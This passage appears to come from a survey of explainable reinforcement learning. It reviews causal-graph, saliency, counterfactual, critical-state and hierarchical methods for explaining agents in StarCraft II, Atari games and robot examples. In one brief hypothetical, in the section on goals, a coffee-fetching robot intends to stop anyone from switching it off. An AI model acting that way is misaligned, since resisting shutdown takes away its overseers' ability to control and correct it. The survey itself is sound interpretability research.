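The same group then studied how people explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) draws on 240 explanations from 30 people who had watched StarCraft II agents. Participants mostly mentioned actions and features of the game, but future actions were the third most common element. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The researchers call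 B the distal action, meaning the later action that the current one makes possible.

The group also identified a weakness in their first model, whose equations describe the environment rather than the policy. Its explanations are therefore what Miller calls justifications, which show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it.

The new model therefore has three parts. A small decision tree imitates the agent's policy and supplies the conditions that led to the action. The hand-drawn causal graph supplies the goal, and a neural network trained on past sequences of actions predicts the distal action. If the agent already runs on a decision tree, the system can use that tree instead of an imitation.

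The paper compares an answer from the tree alone with one from the tree and the causal graph, for the question of why the agent built a supply depot:

| Source | Answer |
|---|---|
| Tree alone | The army has 4 units and there is 1 barracks. |
| Tree and causal graph | The army has 4 units, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. |

The combined answer adds a goal, which the tree does not contain. It also leaves out the barracks, which the researchers consider causally irrelevant because they are not on the causal chain from supply depots to the rewards. However, the barracks are irrelevant only to the action's effects. The tree tests the number of barracks, so that number can affect the choice. In another of the paper's examples, lowering it from 3 to just under 2 changes the tree's action from building a supply depot to building barracks. Anyone debugging the agent would want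 the explanation to keep that condition.

The new model uses the distal action to answer questions such as why the agent trained marines instead of building barracks. The older model's explanation is that marines make the army larger, which serves the goal. The new model's explanation adds that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training marines will enable an attack.

The trees also predicted the agents' actions better than the equations had. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, using the best of three regression methods for the equations and limiting each tree to as many leaves as there are actions:

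| Environment | Equations | Small tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Taxi (pick up and drop off passengers) | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Mountain Car | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 |

### Where distal explanations helped

The researchers tested the new explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the first, the agent fought an enemy, and in the second it rescued a missing unit. In the third, the agent and the participant had to build a series of structures together. Each person saw all three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario. These are the shares of correct answers:

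| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the older causal explanations only in the building task. The causal explanations did less well than in the first study. They did better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, where one of two statistical tests fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The paper gives two slightly different figures for causal explanations in that scenario.

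The researchers say that they do not know why distal explanations helped so much in the building task. One possible reason is that participants in this task chose their own next action, whereas in the other scenarios they predicted the agent's. An explanation that identifies the action the agent is preparing for is close to an instruction for the agent's partner. If so, distal explanations would be useful for teamwork, but the result is weaker evidence that they help people understand the agent in general.

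Neither study included a group that could trace the policy exactly. The tree for StarCraft II has only four leaves, as many as the agent has actions, and it matches the agent 97 per cent of the time. People who had this tree and could read the numbers of units from the screen might have predicted almost every action, and would have been a much tougher comparison than people who saw only videos. The studies show that causal explanations can be better than no explanation, but not whether they add anything for someone who has the tree.

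### Learning the graph from data

Both models need someone to draw a correct graph. The group drew one for each StarCraft II scenario and each of the five other environments, and acknowledges that this may be infeasible for larger problems. Lu and colleagues add that the first model relies on known, abstract variables, such as the number of barracks, which a camera image does not provide.

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience. Their program considers each pair of a current variable $u_i$ and a next-step variable $v_j$, and draws an arrow if they are still statistically dependent once all the other current variables $u_{-i}$ are known:

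$$u_i \rightarrow v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

A neural network then estimates which of these arrows matter for each action. To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps under the agent's policy and highlights every path from the current state to the rewards.

In a StarCraft II task where the agent earns a point for each marine, the program correctly found that barracks require a supply depot, that marines come from barracks, and that supply depots limit the number of marines. In a separate environment designed to contain misleading correlations, it recovered 99.3 per cent of the causal links, compared with 90 per cent without the independence tests.

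However, the graph for the marine task had no arrow from workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not experimented enough with building workers. A missing arrow can therefore mean either that two things are unrelated or that the agent never learned that they are related. A user who asked why the agent built so few workers could not tell from the graph that the agent had missed a good strategy.

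Experimenting on an agent can provide evidence that its ordinary behaviour does not. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) describes an algorithm that changes the starting conditions and queries the agent about what it would do, to learn when each action is possible and what it achieves. The resulting model is provably correct and complete, but only for agents that the paper's type of action model can describe.

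Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, again leave actions off the arrows. They argue that in games with many units, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is always present, so it reveals nothing about strategy. Their graphs instead link features such as how many barracks and soldiers each side has. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how one affects changes in the other, with the remaining features held constant. The program draws an arrow if almost all the estimates have the same sign. These arrows are causal only if no important confounder is missing, which the researchers assume.

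Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs on eight experienced players of strategy games. The players answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. For some questions they had a graph, and for others they had scores for how much each feature mattered. They got all eight answers right with the graphs and four out of eight with the scores. Zhang and colleagues present this as exploratory evidence, since eight people are too few for a statistical comparison. The graphs also needed some explanation. One player saw that two types of unit each reduced the other and thought this was a contradiction, until the experimenter explained that it was a trade-off in what to build.

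Experts still have to choose the features. The researchers describe the graph as a surrogate for the policy's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning. Such graphs predicted actions correctly 86 per cent of the time in a version of MicroRTS, compared with 80 per cent for a decision tree fitted to the same data. In CartPole the tree was more accurate, at 94 per cent against the graph's 91.

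### Explaining causes without a graph

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that does not use a graph, because one that covered every car on a busy road would be huge and soon out of date. CEMA goes back to a moment before the action and simulates many possible futures, including some in which the agent takes the action and others in which it does not.

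CEMA uses these simulations to find two kinds of reason for an action: its purpose and its cause. It finds the purpose by comparing the average of each type of reward in futures with the action and futures without it. It finds the cause by training a simple classifier to predict, from the other cars' behaviour, whether the agent will take the action. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the first answer is that changing lanes gets the car to its destination sooner. If the passenger asks why changing lanes was faster, the answer is that the car in front is slower and is braking. In a user study, people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as good explanations written by other people. Like the simulated foils discussed earlier, CEMA needs a model that can simulate what happens next.

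### Goals and side effects

A causal chain can show everything that follows from an action, but the agent may not have intended all of it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, which Bob did not intend.

Under their basic definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. Bob therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he got the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

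The same test distinguishes the two worlds of the bridge example, which share one decision tree. In world A, guaranteeing that the robot would avoid damage on the bridge in high wind would raise the bridge's value from −9 to −4, above the road's −7. This shows that the robot takes the road to avoid damage. In world B, the same guarantee changes nothing, because damage was never a factor. But guaranteeing that the bridge would take no longer than the road would raise the bridge's value to −7, equal to the road's, which shows that the robot takes the road to save time.

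Unlike reward bars, the test of intention covers intermediate steps that earn no reward. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, operate the machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off first, because it would skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues also propose a version of the test that uses only behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. This works for agents that adapt optimally to such changes. A robot with a fixed decision tree would keep taking the road in high wind after someone made the bridge safe, so researchers would have to retrain it or calculate the values as above.

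## Finding the states that decided an action or an outcome

A causal graph or a test of intention can show what an action was for. An engineer who wants to check whether an agent reacted to the right things needs to know which details of the situation drove the action, what situation would have led to a different one, and at which moments the outcome was still undecided. Researchers have mostly studied these questions in agents that play video games from the screen image, where the state consists of thousands of pixels and a readable policy is hard to get.

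### Blurring parts of the picture

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, find out which parts of an image affect an agent by blurring them one at a time. For each location $(i,j)$ in a frame $I$, they mix the frame with a blurred copy $A$:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is strongest at the chosen location and fades out around it. The researchers then feed the altered frame $I'$ to the policy network and measure how much its scores for the actions, $\pi_u$, change:

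$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Colouring each location by its value of $S$ gives a saliency map. In Pong, for example, the map highlights the ball if blurring it changes the scores a lot.

To test the method, the researchers gave some agents a known flaw. They trained these agents to copy an expert agent from frames with "hint pixels" at the top that gave away the expert's action. Control agents got random hints. Both kinds played at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps made the difference clear, because the flawed agents reacted strongly to the hint pixels.

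The researchers also showed 31 students videos of a flawed agent and a control agent playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 35.5 per cent correctly said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4 per cent chose the flawed one. With the maps, 58.1 per cent chose the control agent and 25.8 per cent chose the flawed one. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching the agents a second time.

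Saliency maps can also help explain poor play. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents did not track the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward and found that an agent got zero points, rather than a penalty, for being caught.

If the policy is a readable tree, a reader can answer such questions with certainty. If no test in the tree uses the hint pixels, they can't affect the action. For a single decision, a reader can change one feature, trace the policy again, and see whether the action changes. But this only works if the features mean something to the reader, which is rarely true of pixels.

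### Which features matter for this particular action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that earlier saliency methods highlight too much. In their chess example, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes almost every move worse for White, so earlier methods mark the queen as important although it plays no part in the trap. Removing one black pawn makes a different move, bishop to b4, more attractive. The method of Greydanus and colleagues marks this pawn too, because it measures changes to all the moves together.

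Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action $\hat a$ is

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Removing a feature turns the state $s$ into $s'$ and lowers this share by $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$. SARFA also measures how much the removal changes the other actions relative to each other. This number, $D_{KL}$, is zero if their proportions stay the same. The saliency combines both:

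$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose that an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and picks the first. This is what happens when one removes different features:

| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions get worse | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action gets worse | 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
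| Another action gets better | 2, 2, 1 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

SARFA filters out the feature that affects all actions equally, like White's queen. It is less effective at filtering out the feature that only improves another action, like the pawn. In this example, $K$ reduces that feature's saliency by less than 0.01. The reduction can be larger in chess, where there are many other moves.

Whether to ignore the pawn depends on the question. The pawn does not help explain why the bishop move works, but it is the reason the bishop went to b6 rather than b4. Answering a contrastive question also requires information about the alternative action. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents a method that could supply this information, because it learns a separate saliency map for every action.

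Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty experienced players, with or without saliency maps of the solution:

| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Change in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

(The paper's text describes the last type of map as slightly better than none, which contradicts these results.) The maps worked as hints, and poor ones were worse than none. The experiment shows that SARFA finds pieces that help people solve the puzzle, but it does not test whether players understood how the chess program had chosen its move.

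### From a highlighted region to a wrong conclusion

People easily read too much into a saliency map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

In Breakout, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often break a tunnel through it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this well-known claim with a version of the game that let them move the bricks sideways while keeping the tunnel intact. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they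 moved them right.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. When the researchers froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse, to different degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The agent was therefore using the score, but the maps did not show how. Measurements over 1,000 frames also did not confirm the impression that the maps highlighted enemies more when they were close, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

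Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. A map can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers should then test by changing the game. The experiments cast more doubt on people's interpretations of the maps than on the maps themselves. Blurring the tunnel may change the agent's scores even if the agent has no general concept of a tunnel. But the maps also have a weakness, because blurring produces images that never occur in the game, and the network may react to them unusually.

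### Testing saliency without people

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compare seven methods for scoring features by how faithful they are to the policy. One test hides the features that a method ranks as most important, by setting them to zero, and counts how often the policy still picks the same action. For a faithful method, this should be rare. Another test hides the features ranked as least important, and here the action should usually stay the same. The table shows some of the results as percentages, averaged over different numbers of hidden features. Lunar Lander has eight numerical features, and in Breakout the features are pixels:

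| Method | Lunar Lander, important hidden | Lunar Lander, unimportant hidden | Breakout, important hidden | Breakout, unimportant hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 12 | 69 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSHAP | 19 | 66 | 16 | 63 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 38 | 35 | 26 | 39 |
| SARFA | 39 | 36 | 25 | 27 |

The methods with "SHAP" in their names build on Shapley values from game theory. They divide an output among the features according to each feature's average contribution when combined with others. In Lunar Lander, SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues ranked features no better than chance. The policy changed its action slightly more often when the researchers hid the features ranked as unimportant than when they hid those ranked as important.

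This is a serious problem for both methods, but the comparison has weaknesses. Setting features to zero, like blurring, can create states that the agent has never seen. For methods that produce negative scores, Xiong and colleagues ranked features both with and without the minus signs and kept the better result. SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' method produce only positive scores, so each had only one ranking tested. Xiong and colleagues also developed one of the methods they compared, TabularSHAP. Which method is most faithful also depends on the test. TabularSHAP did best in seven of eight comparisons that set features to zero, but it was only average when the researchers instead added small random changes to features. In that test, TabularLIME came first in half of the comparisons.

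TabularSHAP trains a large collection of decision trees to imitate the policy, then computes Shapley values for the trees. These values explain the surrogate, but they predicted quite well which features mattered to the original agent.

Xiong and colleagues at the games company NetEase also used TabularSHAP to fix a computer-controlled fighter. The fighter kept attacking twice before using a special skill, although expert players attack once. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to a feature that marked the skill as unavailable. The engineers then found a bug in the game's interface, which failed to register that the fighter was still on the ground after an attack. A readable tree would have made this problem easy to find, because the trace would have included the test for whether the skill was available. But a tree good enough to play a game like this might well be too large to read.

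### Generating a situation that would change the action

A saliency map shows where the agent is sensitive, but not what would have to change there for it to act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a generated image of a counterfactual state, a slightly changed situation in which the agent would take another action.

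Their system compresses each frame into 16 numbers and learns to remove any information from them that would reveal the agent's action. A generator then learns to rebuild the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it must use the probabilities to draw the parts of the image that influenced the action. To create a counterfactual state, the system needs realistic probabilities for the new action $a'$. It starts from the policy network's internal representation of the frame, $z_0$, and looks for a nearby point where $a'$ is likely:

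$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \Big\{ \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z, a')\big) \Big\}$$

The squared distance keeps the change small, and the logarithm falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. (The full method searches in a compressed version of this representation, which makes the images more realistic.) The generator then redraws the frame with the new probabilities.

The researchers tested these images on thirty people who were not experts in machine learning. Two agents played Space Invaders about equally well, but one could not see its own ship. After watching both agents play, 57 per cent of participants identified the flawed one. After studying ten counterfactual states for each agent, 90 per cent did. Sixty per cent could also say what was wrong with it, which none had managed before. The generator never moved the flawed agent's ship, because its position had no influence on what that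 agent did.

Another thirty people saw real frames from the game instead. For each situation, the system found the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. The share of correct answers fell from 63 to 47 per cent, although the drop was not statistically significant. Even among 25 million recorded frames, the closest match often differed in many irrelevant ways, so participants could not tell which difference mattered.

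### Images that fail to change the action

Olson and colleagues' generator is not directly trained to produce images that lead to the new action. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed such images back to five agents. Only 17 to 28 per cent of the images produced the intended action, so the rest were not counterfactual states.

Huber and colleagues instead treat the task as image translation, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent took, then train a network to turn a frame from one group into one that would belong to another. The network must also turn the new image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The agent chose the intended action for 46 to 70 per cent of the generated images. In a Ms. Pac-Man example reproduced in Saulières's survey, Ms. Pac-Man is missing from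 the older method's image, while the newer method's image shows her safe in another part of the maze.

The success rate is still low, but anyone with access to the agent can check an image before showing it to a user. Huber and colleagues' check may also be too strict. Their agents normally see the last four frames, which show how things are moving, but in the check they saw the same image four times, so nothing appeared to move.

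In a user study, participants tried to identify which object in the game mattered most to each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned to hunt blue ghosts, one to eat power pills, and one to avoid dying. Participants who saw only game situations, without explanations, averaged 0.8 out of 3. Those who also saw images made with Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and those who saw the newer images averaged 1.65, significantly more than either of the other groups. But the researchers excluded seven of the thirty people in the newer-image group and nobody in the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the explanations, which could only apply to people who had them, so those who remained in the newer-image group may have been more careful than average.

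Understanding the agents better did not help participants choose which one should play for them when the goal was to score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowing the game. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. Participants were also no more satisfied with the explanations, and some complained about visual errors in the images.

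### A counterfactual the agent could reach

When the policy is a readable tree, a reader can find, without a generator, the nearest leaf that gives the other action. Any state that reaches that leaf leads to that action, because the leaf is part of the policy.

But the smallest change may be impossible in practice. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the definition of a counterfactual used for one-off decisions, such as approving a loan, does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. An agent moves from state to state, and two states that look almost the same can be many moves apart or have no path between them. Putting one eaten pill back in an image of Ms. Pac-Man's maze changes only a few pixels, but no sequence of moves leads from the original state to the altered one, because eaten pills do not return during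 a level. A user who wants to change the outcome needs a state that the agent can reach. In later work that Saulières describes, Gajcin and Dusparic look for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state, so that the user also learns how to reach it. A tree contains no information about which states can follow one another, so a reader would need a model of the environment to check whether a counterfactual state is reachable.

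The agent might also have acted differently in the same state if it had had a different goal or weighed its objectives differently. Gajcin and Dusparic point to agents with several goals, such as a taxi that picks up and drops off passengers, and to agents that balance objectives such as speed and safety. In world A of the bridge example, the robot would have crossed in high wind if damage had counted half as much. The robot's tree does not test how much damage counts, just as it does not test for the bumper.

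### Moments with a lot at stake

An episode can last thousands of steps, and an engineer with an exact tree can trace every one of them without learning which ones mattered. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects moments by how much the agent could lose:

$$\text{importance}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For the hospital robot at the wet junction, turning left is worth 6.56 and going straight is worth 5.67, so the state's importance is the difference, 0.89. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent, keeps the states with the highest importance, and shows a short clip around each. One version, HIGHLIGHTS-Div, also skips states too similar to those it has already selected. Huber and colleagues used this version to pick the situations for their study.

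The formula's drawback is that it depends on the worst available action, however absurd. If the robot at the junction could also drive down a flight of stairs and earn nothing, the importance would rise from 0.89 to 6.56, although the choice between the two routes would be the same. Waiting can have a similar effect. Suppose the robot is in a dry corridor and will deliver its parcel on the second action. Going on is worth 9 and waiting for one step is worth 8.1, so the importance is 0.9, slightly more than at the junction. Olson and colleagues mention an alternative by Sandy Huang and colleagues, which looks for states where one action is clearly better than all the others and so would not be affected by the stairs.

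Importance cannot be calculated from a decision tree that has no Q-values. But if VIPER produced the tree, the Q-values existed during training, because VIPER uses the same gap to decide which states are most important for the tree to get right. Saving them would let a reader see which traces to look at first.

### Steps that decided the result

HIGHLIGHTS finds moments where a mistake would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward, even if the agent handled them well and went on to lose for another reason. *EDGE*, which Wenbo Guo, Xian Wu and colleagues published in 2021, instead trains a model to predict an episode's actual final reward from its sequence of states and actions. The model captures how steps relate to each other within and across episodes, and its last part is a simple regression whose weights show how much each step contributes to the prediction.

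The method needs only recorded episodes, not access to the agent's network. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, take a similar approach. They train a model to predict the total reward from a video, then use masks to find the frames the prediction depends on.

However, a step can predict the result without having decided it. In Pong, the ball passing the paddle perfectly predicts a lost point, but the agent made its mistake earlier, when it could still have reached the ball.

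*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by changing the agent's actions. It trains a second network, the mask, which selects either the agent's own action or a random one at each step. The mask learns to use as many random actions as possible while keeping the final reward about the same. The steps where it keeps the agent's own action are the critical ones.

*RICE* (2024) describes a simpler way to train the mask, by giving it the normal reward plus a bonus for every random action. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's own action there. At the hospital junction, a random choice between the two routes is worth 6.12 on average, which is 0.45 less than turning left. The mask therefore chooses at random if the bonus is 0.5 but keeps the robot's choice if it is 0.2, so the junction counts as critical only with the smaller bonus.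 This means the number of critical steps depends partly on the size of the bonus.

This simpler training could overlook some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent's action is worse than a random one, replacing it increases the mask's reward, so the step looks unimportant. The original StateMask is trained to match the agent's reward, not exceed it, which discourages replacing the action at such a step.

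### Repairing the policy

Guo and colleagues used EDGE to correct errors in trained agents. They identified the most important steps in episodes that the agent had lost, then replayed the episodes with random actions at those steps. If the agent then won, they stored the state and the new action in a table. When the agent later reached a similar state, it could take the stored action instead of its own.

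This takes much less computation than trying alternatives at every step. But the table does not correct the reason for the mistake, and a lucky random action may not work the next time. Cheng and colleagues also used StateMask to patch policy errors and to attack agents, since an attacker who knows the critical steps knows when to interfere. They report that its explanations were more faithful than those of earlier methods.

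*RICE* goes further and retrains the agent. It starts some episodes at the usual starting point and others at critical states from earlier episodes, where the agent then explores new actions. It mixes the two because training only from critical states could make the agent too specialised in them.

These methods identify the critical step, but not what in the policy went wrong. If the agent runs on a decision tree, the trace at that step leads to the test and the leaf that produced the bad action. The engineer can then change that leaf or add a test above it, and see exactly which other states the change affects. The engineer can't see this from a table of stored actions, because the table's effect depends on which future states count as similar to the stored ones.

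## Explaining an action by the subtask it serves

An action can look odd when it makes sense only as part of a longer task. Suppose the door to the ward is locked, and the key hangs in a storeroom to the left of the junction. The hospital robot arrives with its parcel and turns left, away from the ward. In its decision tree, the branch for a robot without the key leads to "left" at this junction. Over the next twenty steps, other branches lead to "right", "straight on" and "left" again. A nurse who asks why the robot turned left wants to hear "to fetch the key". She might guess this from the test for the key, but the tree contains only conditions and single actions, not subtasks such as fetching the key.

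Hierarchical reinforcement learning makes the subtask an explicit part of the policy. A high-level controller picks a subtask $g$, and a low-level controller picks actions to complete it:

$$g \sim \pi_{\text{high}}(\cdot \mid s), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{low}}(\cdot \mid s, g)$$

The high-level controller chooses again only when the current subtask ends, so $g$ stays the same for many steps, and the system can report it for any of them. Researchers often describe subtasks as options, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option consists of the states where it can start, the policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule for when it ends. For example, "fetch the key" could start wherever the robot lacks the key and end once it picks the key up.

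Researchers developed such hierarchies to make agents learn better, not to explain the agents. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, and 12 of them focus on making the policy interpretable.

### Instructions in words

Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to handle coloured blocks in Minecraft. It had 24 tasks, which were to find, get, put down or stack blocks of each of six colours. The agent learned them in stages, and each stage added a policy on top of the previous ones. At every step, the new policy can take an action itself or send the policy below it a two-word instruction, such as "Find blue".

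In one example, the task "Stack blue" leads to the instruction "Get blue", which leads to "Find blue" and then a left turn. Someone who asks why the agent turned left can follow these instructions back up to the task. The agent turned left to get a blue block for stacking.

The choice of instruction also depends on what usually came next in successful episodes. Leaving out some details, the probability of the next instruction is

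$$P(g_t \mid s_t, g_{t-1}) \propto \pi^{\text{inst}}(g_t \mid s_t)\; \rho(g_t \mid g_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi^{\text{inst}}$ is a neural network's preference in the current state, and $\rho$ is how often $g_t$ followed $g_{t-1}$ in those episodes. Suppose the network has no preference between "Put blue" and "Find blue", but "Put blue" came next nine times as often. The agent will then choose "Put blue" nine times in ten solely because of that past frequency, and a reader can't tell this from the instruction alone.

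Shu and colleagues mainly measured performance. They trained the agent in two small rooms, then removed the wall between them. The table compares its success rates with those of a flat policy, which goes straight from the state and task to an action:

| Task | Hierarchy, small room | Flat, small room | Hierarchy, big room | Flat, big room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
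| Get | 97.0% | 96.5% | 64.8% | 45.0% |
| Put | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | not learned | 61.3% | not learned |

The hierarchy did better in the big room mainly because it could repeat an instruction until the agent succeeded. One sample plan shows "Find" twice in a row for this reason, so a reader can see that the first attempt failed. These sample plans are the only evidence that the system is interpretable, since Shu and colleagues did not test them on people.

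### A plan made of symbols

In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) use a planner as the high-level controller. They tested it on the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down several ladders, fetch a key and return to open a door. The key earns 100 points and the door 300. The best solution takes more than 200 actions, and an ordinary DQN often scores nothing.

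The researchers wrote rules for moving between six locations and defined 13 subtasks, each with a start and an end. A program recognises the locations on the screen. The planner puts together a sequence of subtasks, and a neural network learns to carry out each one. A meta-controller tracks how much reward each subtask brings. If the network completes a subtask in fewer than 90 per cent of recent attempts, the meta-controller gives that subtask a large penalty, which steers the planner away from it.

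These are some of the subtasks:

| Subtask | Learned | In the final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Middle platform to lower right ladder, without the key | yes | yes |
| Lower left ladder to key | yes | yes |
| Middle platform to right door, with the key | yes | yes |
| Middle platform to right door, without the key | yes | no |
| Lower right ladder straight to key | no | no |

A viewer may wonder why the agent climbs down a ladder when the door is on the same level as the platform. According to the plan, it is going to get the key. The table also explains why it doesn't go straight to the door. The agent had learned to walk there without the key, but doing so earns no reward.

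The agent found a plan for collecting the key after about 500,000 steps of experience and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. An earlier hierarchical method could not do so reliably after 2.5 million.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the planner on a taxi that could drop off a passenger or collect a coupon worth 10 points. As they lowered the reward for the drop-off, the best plan eventually became to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. Their system switched to this plan, while an older system with a fixed goal kept delivering the passenger. A passenger who could see the new plan would learn that it no longer included dropping them off.

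The researchers call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and argue that readers can easily follow the learning process from their charts. Like Shu and colleagues, they did not test this on other people.

### What a reward comparison means without a goal

A subtask can also help people interpret other explanations. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley and colleagues (2021) found no attempts to explain an agent's behaviour by its currently selected goal. In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) combined such goals with reward bars.

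Their simulated robot moves in steps of 25 centimetres and has to visit two places, one on the left and one on the right, in either order. There is an obstacle on the left. The reward has one part for navigation and one for keeping away from the obstacle.

The researchers first trained a robot without a hierarchy and put it halfway between the two places. The bars slightly favoured a step east, and the bars for the obstacle were low. The robot might have been heading for the place on the right, or it might have been about to step east and then turn back towards the obstacle, in which case the low bars would be worrying. When the researchers changed the state so that the robot had already visited the right-hand place, the bars for the obstacle grew. The bars therefore depended on the robot's destination, which an observer could not see.

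In the hierarchical version, the high-level controller picks a target from a grid of 121 points and the low-level controller drives there. This makes the bars easier to interpret:

- If the obstacle is between the robot and its target, the robot goes south. This does not bring it closer to the target, but the obstacle bars show that it avoids a larger penalty.
- If the target is on the other side, the robot goes east. South would still be slightly better for avoiding the obstacle, but the navigation bars show that this advantage is too small to matter.

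A step east takes the robot to the same spot in both cases, but the penalty it expects from the obstacle is ten times larger in the first case because of what it will do afterwards.

Rietz and colleagues conclude that local explanations strictly need a goal, or something like it, wherever several policies are equally good. This is too strong if a reliable simulator is available, because running the policy forward would also show where the robot is heading. Their argument applies better to a real robot, where an observer has to decide whether to intervene before seeing what happens.

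The target also explains only a short part of the robot's route. The robot should reach it within ten steps, so it is at most 2.5 metres away in an arena 12 metres wide. An observer learns where the robot is going next, but not why it chose to visit the left-hand place first. In principle the high-level reward could be split into bars too, but in this experiment it was a single number.

### Whether the agent pursues the subtask

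A label such as "fetch the key" is faithful only if the low-level controller acts to fetch the key. Lyu and colleagues' 90 per cent rule is a useful check, because the label is a poor match for a controller that rarely completes the subtask. The check has to continue during training, because success can be lost: one subtask, which led to a spot beside a rotating skull, reached a success rate of 90 per cent and then fell back to zero.

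Even a perfect success rate doesn't prove that a controller has learned the intended subtask. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the key is always in the same place, so a controller that has learned to fetch the key behaves like one that has learned to walk to that spot. To tell them apart, researchers would have to move the key, as Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks in Breakout.

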